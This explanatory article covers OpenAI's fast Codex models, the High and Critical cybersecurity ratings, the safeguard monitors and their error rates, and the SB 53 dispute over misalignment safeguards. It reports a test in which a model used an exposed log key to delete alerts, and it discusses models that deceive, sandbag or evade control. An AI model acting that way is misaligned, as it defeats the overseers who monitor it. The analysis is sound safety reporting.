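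### Why GPUs remained the cheaper choice

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that GPUs still deliver "the most cost effective tokens for broad usage". It gave no reason, but the main one is probably batching, in which a server uses each weight it reads for many users' requests at once. If reading all the weights once takes 10 milliseconds, a server with one user produces 100 tokens a second. With 50 users it can produce close to 5,000, which cuts the cost per token almost fiftyfold, although each user still gets only 100 tokens a second.

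A wafer can batch requests too, but every user's conversation takes up memory, and the model's weights leave little room for conversations in the wafer's 44 gigabytes. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes. A company with millions of users who can wait a minute for an answer therefore has good reason to serve them on GPUs and reserve the wafers for users who need faster answers.

GPUs can also get more tokens from each reading of the weights. In a later post on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes using a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. If the proposals are right, one reading yields several tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, launched and monitored the training, and intervened when hardware failed. Token generation became over 15% more efficient. The February announcement included no measured result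 like this one or the same model's cut in serving costs.

### How long a task takes

Generation is only part of what a user waits for. To compare Spark with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI estimated the length of a task as a sum of four parts:

task time = output tokens ÷ generation speed + prefill tokens ÷ prefill speed + tool time + network delay

Prefill is the processing of the prompt before the model generates its first new token. The model handles all the uncached input in a single arithmetic-heavy pass, so fast memory helps prefill less than it helps generation.

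Not counting prefill and network delay, an agent would take 4 seconds to write 4,000 tokens at 1,000 tokens a second, and 60 seconds at a fifteenth of that speed. If it then runs tests for 30 seconds, the totals are 34 and 90 seconds, so the whole task is only 2.6 times as fast.

By default, Spark makes small, targeted edits and does not run tests unless the user asks. In the example, skipping the tests cuts the time from 34 seconds to 4, which restores the full fifteenfold speed advantage but leaves the user with untested code.

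Network delay matters more as generation gets faster. OpenAI's engineers noticed this while training Spark and reworked how the user's computer communicates with the company's servers. They introduced a WebSocket, a connection that stays open while the agent works, and changed how sessions start and how text streams back. These changes cut the overhead of each round trip by 80%, the overhead per token by 30% and the time to the first token by 50%.

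The percentages apply to the overhead, not to the whole task. If an agent makes 20 round trips with half a second of overhead each, the total overhead falls from 10 seconds to 2. A model that writes its 4,000 tokens in 4 seconds then finishes the job in 6 seconds instead of 14, while one that needs 60 seconds to write them finishes in 62 instead of 70. OpenAI switched the new connection on for Spark first and planned to make it the default for every model, so GPT-5.3-Codex users also stood to gain, though less noticeably.

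### What the speed cost in accuracy

The Decoder reported that Spark scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line work, compared with 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Those scores correspond to about 52 and 69 of the 89 tasks. Spark also scored lower than GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 64.0% in December. Cerebras (2026) chose an easier comparison in its announcement, writing that Spark gave more capable responses than GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, an older small model.

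The speed advantage also depends on the comparison. Vaughan puts it at roughly 15 times, measured against GPT-5.3-Codex at xhigh, the setting at which the larger model reasons longest. The day after the launch, the developer Nicholas Van Landschoot argued that at equal accuracy Spark was only 1.37 times as fast, according to 新智元's *OpenAI关停史上最快模型* (2026). OpenAI's own results on SWE-Bench Pro point the same way:

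| Model | Time per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spark | 1 to 2 minutes | 47% to 51% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 minutes | 51% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 9 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 16 minutes | 57% |

Someone satisfied with a score of 51% could lower the larger model's reasoning effort and wait about a minute longer than with Spark. Most of the reported speed-up came from comparing a quick attempt with a very thorough one.

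Spark could still save time as a first try. Suppose it takes two minutes and succeeds half the time, and the user turns to the larger model, which takes nine minutes, only when Spark fails. If checking a result takes one minute, this averages 2 + 1 + ½ × (9 + 1) = 8 minutes, compared with 10 for going straight to the larger model. If checking takes five minutes, both routes average 14, and if it takes longer, trying Spark first is slower. So Spark suited subtle bugs much less than changes a person can judge at a glance, such as page layout, which is the sort of work Cerebras recommended it for.

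### Anthropic's fast mode

Anthropic had released a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February, five days before Spark. It runs the same model about 2.5 times as fast, with no loss of quality. Willison (2026) calculated in *Claude* that customers paid six times the normal rate: $30 per million input tokens instead of $5, and $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. A discount halved the fast prices until 16 February. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic recommended fast mode for live debugging and the standard mode for long unattended runs.

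If Opus 4.6 also needed 60 seconds to write 4,000 tokens, fast mode would cut that to 24. Including the 30-second test run, the whole job would take 54 seconds instead of 90, making it 1.7 times as fast, and the output would cost 60 cents instead of 10. Spark would finish in 34 seconds at no extra charge to a Pro subscriber, but it would be more likely to get the job wrong.

Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the current guide for developers, attributes the speed to "a faster inference configuration" without further detail. It adds that the speedup applies to generating output, not to the time to the first token. My guess is that Anthropic uses smaller batches, which would fit both the speed and the price because fewer customers would share each reading of the weights.

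The premium has since come down. Fast mode for Opus 4.8 cost $10 and $50, twice the standard price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. For Opus 5.5, it costs $8 and $40. Anthropic no longer offers fast mode for Opus 4.6, and requests for it mostly run at normal speed.

### Spark's retirement

Some developers used Spark alongside stronger models. Ryan Vogel had GPT-5.4 make the plan and GPT-5.3-Codex write the code, and used Spark to explore the codebase, look things up and give a second opinion. Jason Liu, who later joined the Codex team, ran 20 Spark agents at once to search through files. These jobs suit a fast model because a person or a stronger model decides what to do with the findings.

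Others gave up on Spark. One developer said that just reading a project's logs filled the context window and forced him to start a new conversation. Another called Spark fun but "terrible", and had not used it for months. Several people who regretted its retirement mainly missed its separate usage limit, which they had saved for when their main allowance ran out.

Sottiaux announced in the second week of September that OpenAI would retire Spark the following week, seven months after its release. He said that use had kept falling and that OpenAI now had clearly better models. 吕 (2026) argues in *OpenAI“去英伟达化”首个试验品退役，模型行业进入快速淘汰期* that Spark had lost its purpose a month earlier, when OpenAI began running a full-sized model on the same hardware.

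### Larger models on Cerebras hardware

OpenAI and Cerebras had planned that step from the start. Their January agreement covered up to 750 megawatts of computing power, delivered in stages until 2028, and Cerebras later valued it at more than $20 billion. In February, OpenAI said it was working with Cerebras to deploy its larger frontier models, and Cerebras expected to serve the largest ones before the end of 2026.

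There were reasons to doubt it. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs at least 23 wafers. 虎嗅网 pointed out in June that the links between wafers carry only 150 gigabytes a second, less than a sixth of the rate for a single Nvidia GPU, and that SRAM had stopped getting denser. On that view, Cerebras depended on small models catching up with large ones.

On 13 August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reported that Cerebras was now running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras had divided the model's layers among many wafers. Each wafer keeps its own weights and passes on only the intermediate result for each token, which is much smaller than the weights. If that result were 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, sending it over a 150-gigabyte-per-second link would take about 0.2 microseconds.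 At 750 tokens a second, the whole system has 1.3 milliseconds per token, so the slow links between wafers hardly matter. But a token has to pass through every wafer before that user's next token can start, so one user keeps only one wafer busy at a time, and Cerebras needs other users to keep the rest busy.

On 31 July, two weeks before the announcement, Cerebras timed both versions on six GDPval office tasks where the results matched in quality. The average time fell from 7.7 minutes to 83 seconds, making the fast version 5.6 times as fast. Tools and other delays explain only part of the gap between that and the advertised 14 times. Generation time fell from 7.5 minutes to 68 seconds, a gain of 6.6 times, so the advertised figure is a peak that these tasks did not reach. The average also covers only six tasks, which Cerebras selected.

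OpenAI had therefore kept the promise by August, though only for a select group of customers, with more to follow as capacity grew. After that, the fast service no longer ran only on Cerebras chips. By 1 October, OpenAI was selling an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the standard speed. It was open to API customers and eligible Codex users, according to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026). This was a wider release than Sol's in August. GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast followed later that month, at up to 300 tokens a second in Codex, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), which does not name the hardware. That is up to eight times the standard rate, but less than half the speed Cerebras had reached with GPT-5.6 Sol.

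OpenAI remained a Cerebras customer. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that Cerebras had a $26 billion backlog of orders at the end of September, a significant part of it from OpenAI. OpenAI also has a financial interest in the company's success because it lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants that could give it about 12% of the shares.

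In an interview reported in 许's *OpenAI高管预判*, Sottiaux predicted that speeds like Ultrafast's would be close to the default within one or two years. In OpenAI's own research, staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but OpenAI wrote that Ultrafast was making several rounds possible within one working day. A faster model can write the code for an experiment and summarise the results sooner, but it cannot shorten a training run that needs six hours of chip time, which OpenAI's formula counts as tool time.

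## The "High" cybersecurity rating and its safeguards

OpenAI could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, as it had for Spark. An agent that is good at finding bugs is usually also good at finding security flaws, which its user can either fix or exploit. In December 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High and predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future". Seven weeks later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

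A model meets the threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter to real attackers. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend, and an exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it.

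### Why OpenAI applied the rating without proof

Altman announced that the model "hits 'high'" in a post that Goldman quoted on launch day. OpenAI was more careful in the system card, saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause more damage or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill and set a passing score. OpenAI treats failing any of the three tests as a sign that a model is below High. Passing all three does not prove that a model is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High in its usual way.

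Treating the model as High was sensible because rating it too low could have done more harm than rating it too high. With too low a rating, attackers could have used a very capable assistant with few checks on them, whereas an unnecessarily high rating would mean that some security professionals had to prove their identity or put up with refusals.

### The three tests

| Test | Skill it should indicate | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
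|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Whole attacks | 8 of 15 scenarios (53%) | 12 of 15 scenarios (80%) |

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or cracks a code to retrieve hidden text called the flag. OpenAI used public puzzles of professional difficulty and gave the model a Linux computer with common security tools. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one attempt in a set of 12 succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor. The puzzles test isolated technical skills along a path planned in advance, so they cannot show whether a model could run a long campaign against a messy real network. Because the puzzles are public, a model may also have seen some of the solutions in training.

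CVE-Bench uses real vulnerabilities in web applications, such as online shops and content-management systems. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges because it had technical trouble with the rest. It did not tell the model what the flaw was or show it the application's source code, so the model had to probe the application from outside. The score is the average over three attempts at each challenge, or 102 attempts in all. The gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts and could easily be due to chance.

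OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it lacked operational consistency, which CVE-Bench is supposed to indicate. If CVE-Bench decided the rating, only a handful of attempts separated that model from GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High. Cyber Range may have counted too, since OpenAI did not state the passing scores in the text of the card. CVE-Bench is also a limited guide to severe harm because it tests flaws in web applications, which are generally less useful to an attacker than flaws in an operating system.

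### Cyber Range and its lenient pass mark

Cyber Range is the most realistic of the three tests and the only one on which GPT-5.3-Codex clearly improved. The model gets a goal inside a simulated network and has to make a plan, find weaknesses and combine them, often moving from one machine to another.

Three of its passes were in scenarios that no earlier model had solved. In one, the model had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and then exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the relevant memory addresses. In another, the model had to control a compromised machine over an unreliable connection, which took a lot of trial and error. The third relied on a vulnerability published in 2025. OpenAI had meant to let the model look it up online, but GPT-5.3-Codex found it without browsing.

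Two of GPT-5.3-Codex's other gains over GPT-5.2-Codex were in scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model before that, had already solved. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight, so the count can fall even when OpenAI considers the newer model stronger.

The scoring helps explain this, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). If it had that chance in every scenario, it would be expected to pass about 12 of the 15, the same number as GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was probably far more reliable than that in the seven scenarios that all four models passed, but the number of passes doesn't measure its success rate per try.

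A lenient pass mark makes sense for a test meant to rule out a danger, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. But real attackers often can't keep trying, because a failed attempt may alert the network's defenders, whom Cyber Range mostly leaves out. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulated networks are not hardened and contain fewer distractions than real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario in which the defences temporarily lock out an agent that sets off too many alarms.

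The model nearly passed that scenario in a way OpenAI had not intended. After setting off alarms, it found a key in a log that OpenAI's test system had left exposed, used it to delete the alerts and retrieved the flag. OpenAI closed the gap, and the model kept trying similar methods without success. The episode no longer counted as a pass, but it was still evidence of skill, because real intruders also look for carelessly stored keys.

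For Leaked Token, another failed scenario, the system card's text credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a pass, but its results table credits GPT-5.2-Codex. The table is probably right, because the overall pass rates of 60% and 53% match the passes it lists. OpenAI found an unintended flaw in the scenario around the release of GPT-5.2-Codex and has since fixed it, so that model may have passed an easier version.

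### What outside testers found

The security firm Irregular tested a nearly finished version of GPT-5.3-Codex on its own challenges. It ran the model in Codex at the highest reasoning setting, with web search on and the sandbox off. When the agent gave up or asked for a hint, Irregular told it to continue. These are the average success rates:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
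|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly better than GPT-5.2-Codex at network attacks, but not in the other two categories. The general model GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had never treated as High in cybersecurity, equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three. Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, where it solved none of the challenges. These are longer and require a model to plan an operation in several stages, keep within constraints and recover when the situation changes.

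If OpenAI had used Irregular's challenges as its indicators, it would have had little reason to rate GPT-5.3-Codex above GPT-5.2. On Cyber Range, however, GPT-5.2 had the lowest pass rate of the four models, at 47%. That figure is unfairly low, because OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 in only 11 of the 15 scenarios, of which it passed seven (64%), and apparently counted the other four as failures. The harness may also have affected the comparison on Irregular's challenges, as it did on Terminal-Bench, because Irregular appears to have run the older models in its own harness.

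The difference in scoring matters more. Irregular reported a model's average success rate, while OpenAI counted whether it succeeded at least once in 16 tries. A model can do well by OpenAI's measure and still be too unreliable to run an operation alone. The score of zero on CyScenarioBench suggests that this was true of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it is the best evidence that the model could not automate whole attacks.

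OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, supports this. It reports that even GPT-5.6 Sol could not autonomously carry out attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. The February threshold refers only to "reasonably hardened" targets, which leaves some room for doubt, but GPT-5.3-Codex, a weaker model from five months earlier, is unlikely to have done much better.

A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and the evidence on this was less reassuring. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and used it to find previously unknown bugs in real software, which it planned to report to the makers. According to OpenAI, the model was still producing new results after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. CAISI's security experts were directing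 the work, so this does not show full automation, but it was a good reason not to rule out High. The outside tests fit the cautious wording in the system card much better than Altman's statement that the model had reached the threshold.

### The safeguards

Much security work is dual-use, meaning that defenders and attackers can use the same techniques. OpenAI divides requests into low-risk dual use, such as ordinary security education; high-risk dual use, such as having an agent search well-defended systems for vulnerabilities; and harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or planting malware on someone else's computer.

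As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests and refuse harmful actions. For high-risk dual-use requests, the model was trained to be as helpful as it can while leaving out dangerous details. Elsewhere in the card, however, OpenAI describes the model as simply completing dual-use requests. In OpenAI's tests, the model followed the company's cyber policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less often than GPT-5.2, but it was more helpful than GPT-5.2 with legitimate work.

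The second safeguard is an automatic monitor with two stages. A small, fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then categorizes it. The monitor covers users' prompts, the agent's tool calls and its output. This is more informative than looking at a single request, because how alarming a request looks doesn't reliably show whether it is part of an attack or a repair.

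When the monitor detects high-risk activity, OpenAI can reroute some of the traffic to a less capable model, which it does not name in the card. GPT-5.2 is the obvious candidate, but in Irregular's tests it did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on all three types of challenge. Rerouting an attacker to GPT-5.2 would therefore achieve little, unless the attack needed the kind of long, persistent work at which GPT-5.3-Codex had improved.

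OpenAI also records risky behavior as strikes against each account, which add up over time. It sends some cases to human reviewers and can then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. This can catch someone whose requests look acceptable one at a time. For the delayed API, OpenAI planned to let companies label each request with an identifier for the customer who made it, so that OpenAI could act against one person without cutting off everyone who uses the company's product.

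The last safeguard is Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives people more freedom once they have verified their identity. At launch, anyone logged in could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but people who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. Verified users could take malware apart to see how it works, or do penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its systems and find the weak points. They still could not attack systems without permission. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also describes an invitation-only level for researchers who needed more permissive models, and a commitment of $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

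### The cost of false alarms

The monitor's performance is measured by recall, the share of dangerous material it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. On a difficult set of user prompts, the reasoning model had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%. At those rates, out of 1,000 dangerous prompts, it would catch 778 and miss 222. It would also flag about 1,319 legitimate prompts, or about 1.7 for every dangerous one it caught. For the model's responses, recall was higher, at 88.8%, but precision was only 24.1%, which means more than three false alarms for each correct one.

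OpenAI chose this balance because it would rather interrupt some legitimate work than miss more attacks. It filled the test with borderline cases and with attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the figures do not measure how the monitor performs in ordinary use.

In ordinary use, the monitor should wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless prompts, but dangerous prompts are also much rarer. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 security-related prompts are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Because dangerous prompts are so rare, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

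A false alarm might mean a worse answer from a weaker model, an interrupted job or a mark against the user's account. False alarms are most likely to affect people whose work most resembles an attack, many of whom are defenders. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from someone who has stolen it. False alarms also help attackers, because human reviewers have to sort through them before they reach a real case.

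### Why OpenAI released the model anyway

Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, found ways past the safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI gave three main reasons for accepting the risk that someone would find more ways around the safeguards. Finding one takes a lot of effort, people who succeed are still monitored and may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to fix publicly discovered weaknesses quickly with the help of a bug bounty, which pays people to report them. It also argued that severe harm requires a sustained campaign rather than a single forbidden answer, which gives the company more chances to notice an attacker.

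The argument about campaigns is persuasive because account records are much better for spotting a pattern over weeks than for stopping one bad request. The argument about monitoring is weaker, since a monitor offers much less protection if the trick that fools the model also fools the monitor. OpenAI also admitted that attackers might pass the identity check and that banned users might return under new names.

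Holding the model back would also have had a downside. OpenAI expected other companies to release many models with similar abilities soon, including open-weight ones that anyone can download and run without a monitor, and it wanted defenders to have time to find and repair flaws first. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a weaker reason to offer the same abilities to every paying subscriber by default.

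The Safety Advisory Group's decision concerned people misusing the model. A separate dispute arose over whether OpenAI also needed safeguards against the model's own misbehavior inside the company.

### From High to Critical

| Model | Date in 2026 | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | Treated as High |
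| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | Critical |

High soon became the normal rating for OpenAI's main models, while their abilities kept rising. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, though this figure does not separate attacks from false alarms. OpenAI conceded that the change would inconvenience legitimate users, and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

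In August, OpenAI applied its February reasoning to the next level up, Critical. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming Astra model, so it paused some of the work and slowed the model down. This was a much bigger sacrifice than in February, when OpenAI still released GPT-5.3-Codex to all its paying subscribers.

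A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met this threshold. OpenAI had more direct evidence for Astra than it had for GPT-5.3-Codex. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to take control of commands on the underlying computer. It also found flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain full control.

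OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. Astra's own answers therefore depend partly on who is asking, whereas the February safeguards were based mainly on the request, with account records as a backup.

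Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November ratings for GPT-6.2, which place both Astra and Sol at Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold in AI self-improvement, nine months after the company ruled out that level for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How trusted access developed

Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot. By 14 April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI added more levels of access, the highest of which offers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose use it could not see, such as those who had arranged for it to keep none of their data. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber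 to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to test the model's abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows what the levels meant in practice with an example in which someone asks for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability to check a repair. An ordinary user gets a warning or an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. A verified defender gets the demonstration, but the model declines to run it against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that, and OpenAI reserved it for specialised, authorised work. The company said this model was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, since a stolen account would give a criminal the same access.

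In August, OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for security work. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically to find and test vulnerabilities, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. At the time, many defenders were having trouble with frequent refusals from the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). So six months of adjustments had not removed the friction that OpenAI had expected in February.

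With Astra, OpenAI reversed the February default, which had let every logged-in user try advanced security work. It opened such work to a small group of testers first and planned to admit Daybreak Blue members later. OpenAI expected the new checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

The specialised models became more capable as well as more permissive. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, after training it to stay within limits set by the researcher, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. These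 results, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), are much closer to the automated discovery and exploitation in the High definition than anything OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex.

At the start of December, OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, for eligible customers. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business would offer up to $25 million in cloud credits for protecting critical services and send joint teams of engineers to help customers use the models. OpenAI had not yet announced a price or a date for wider access.

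## The dispute over OpenAI's safety framework and California law

OpenAI designed the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex mainly to stop customers from misusing it. But OpenAI's staff also used the model to work on the code and training runs that produce its successors. For that use, the Preparedness Framework seemed to require protection against the model itself, which OpenAI did not claim to have when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Within five days, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking a California law that had taken effect five weeks before the release.

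### What SB 53 requires

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, under which such a company must:

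- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments, for which a system card will do;
- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any risk assessments of the company's internal use of its models;
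- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

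SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety commitments but requires it to keep the ones it publishes. A company that breaks those commitments, or misleads the public about them, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

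### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers several protections. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) describes one of them as "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The safeguards are supposed to catch models that deceive people, hide their abilities or sabotage research.

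OpenAI addressed this requirement in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant that the safeguards are needed when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

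The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, did not accept the explanation. Its complaint, as described by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, runs as follows:

1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which triggered the duty to have misalignment safeguards.
2. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deploying the model.
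3. Even if the duty applies only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could not show that this one lacked it. The company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.
4. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework and that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed OpenAI's full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based this conclusion on proxy evaluations, which measure autonomy indirectly, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research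 or copy itself out of the company's control.

OpenAI hardly contested the second step. It had written a full internal report on its safeguards against misuse by customers, but it conceded that its monitoring would not be adequate for such a report on risks from internal deployment. The dispute is therefore about whether the duty applied.

### The two readings of the framework

Nathan Calvin of Encode thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan. After reading the documents, he wrote, "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me." Mowshowitz also found the passage unambiguous and thought the stricter policy was the right one.

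The wording favours them. Nolan's summary lists the misalignment safeguards alongside tighter security, protection against misuse and help for defenders, with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI concedes much of this. It promised to make its intended meaning "more explicit in future versions", which suggests that readers of the existing version could easily miss it. It put "in conjunction with" in quotation marks, but did not identify in its note a passage of the framework that sets the autonomy condition.

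The purpose of the rule gives some support to OpenAI's reading. A model needs more than skill at breaking into computers to sabotage a laboratory. If it loses track of its plan after an hour, that skill may be of little use, and heavy safeguards would slow researchers down for little benefit.

The definition of High capability in cybersecurity already includes much of the autonomy that OpenAI treats as a separate condition. A model that reaches High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets already works alone for long stretches. The extra condition would matter mainly for models that reach High the other way, by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and for models like GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI treats as High only as a precaution.

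The two readings give different answers in only some cases:

| A model treated as High in cybersecurity | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy shown | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Long-range autonomy ruled out | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| Long-range autonomy uncertain | Safeguards required | Depends on who has to prove what |

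OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company had said ten months earlier that a test was needed.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy in opposite ways. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out High capability, but it took the lack of evidence that the model had the necessary autonomy as a reason to do without the safeguards. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have followed its cybersecurity rule in both cases. That would have been more consistent, since a wrong guess about autonomy could also do serious harm.

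### How autonomous the model was

OpenAI named only one proxy test, Terminal-Bench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 13 points higher than its predecessor. It did not say what score would have raised concern. Elsewhere in the system card, it cited "improved long-horizon autonomy" among the signs that the model might be High in cybersecurity. The two statements do not contradict each other, because a model can improve without reaching a dangerous level. But without a threshold, nobody outside the company could tell how close the model had come to that level.

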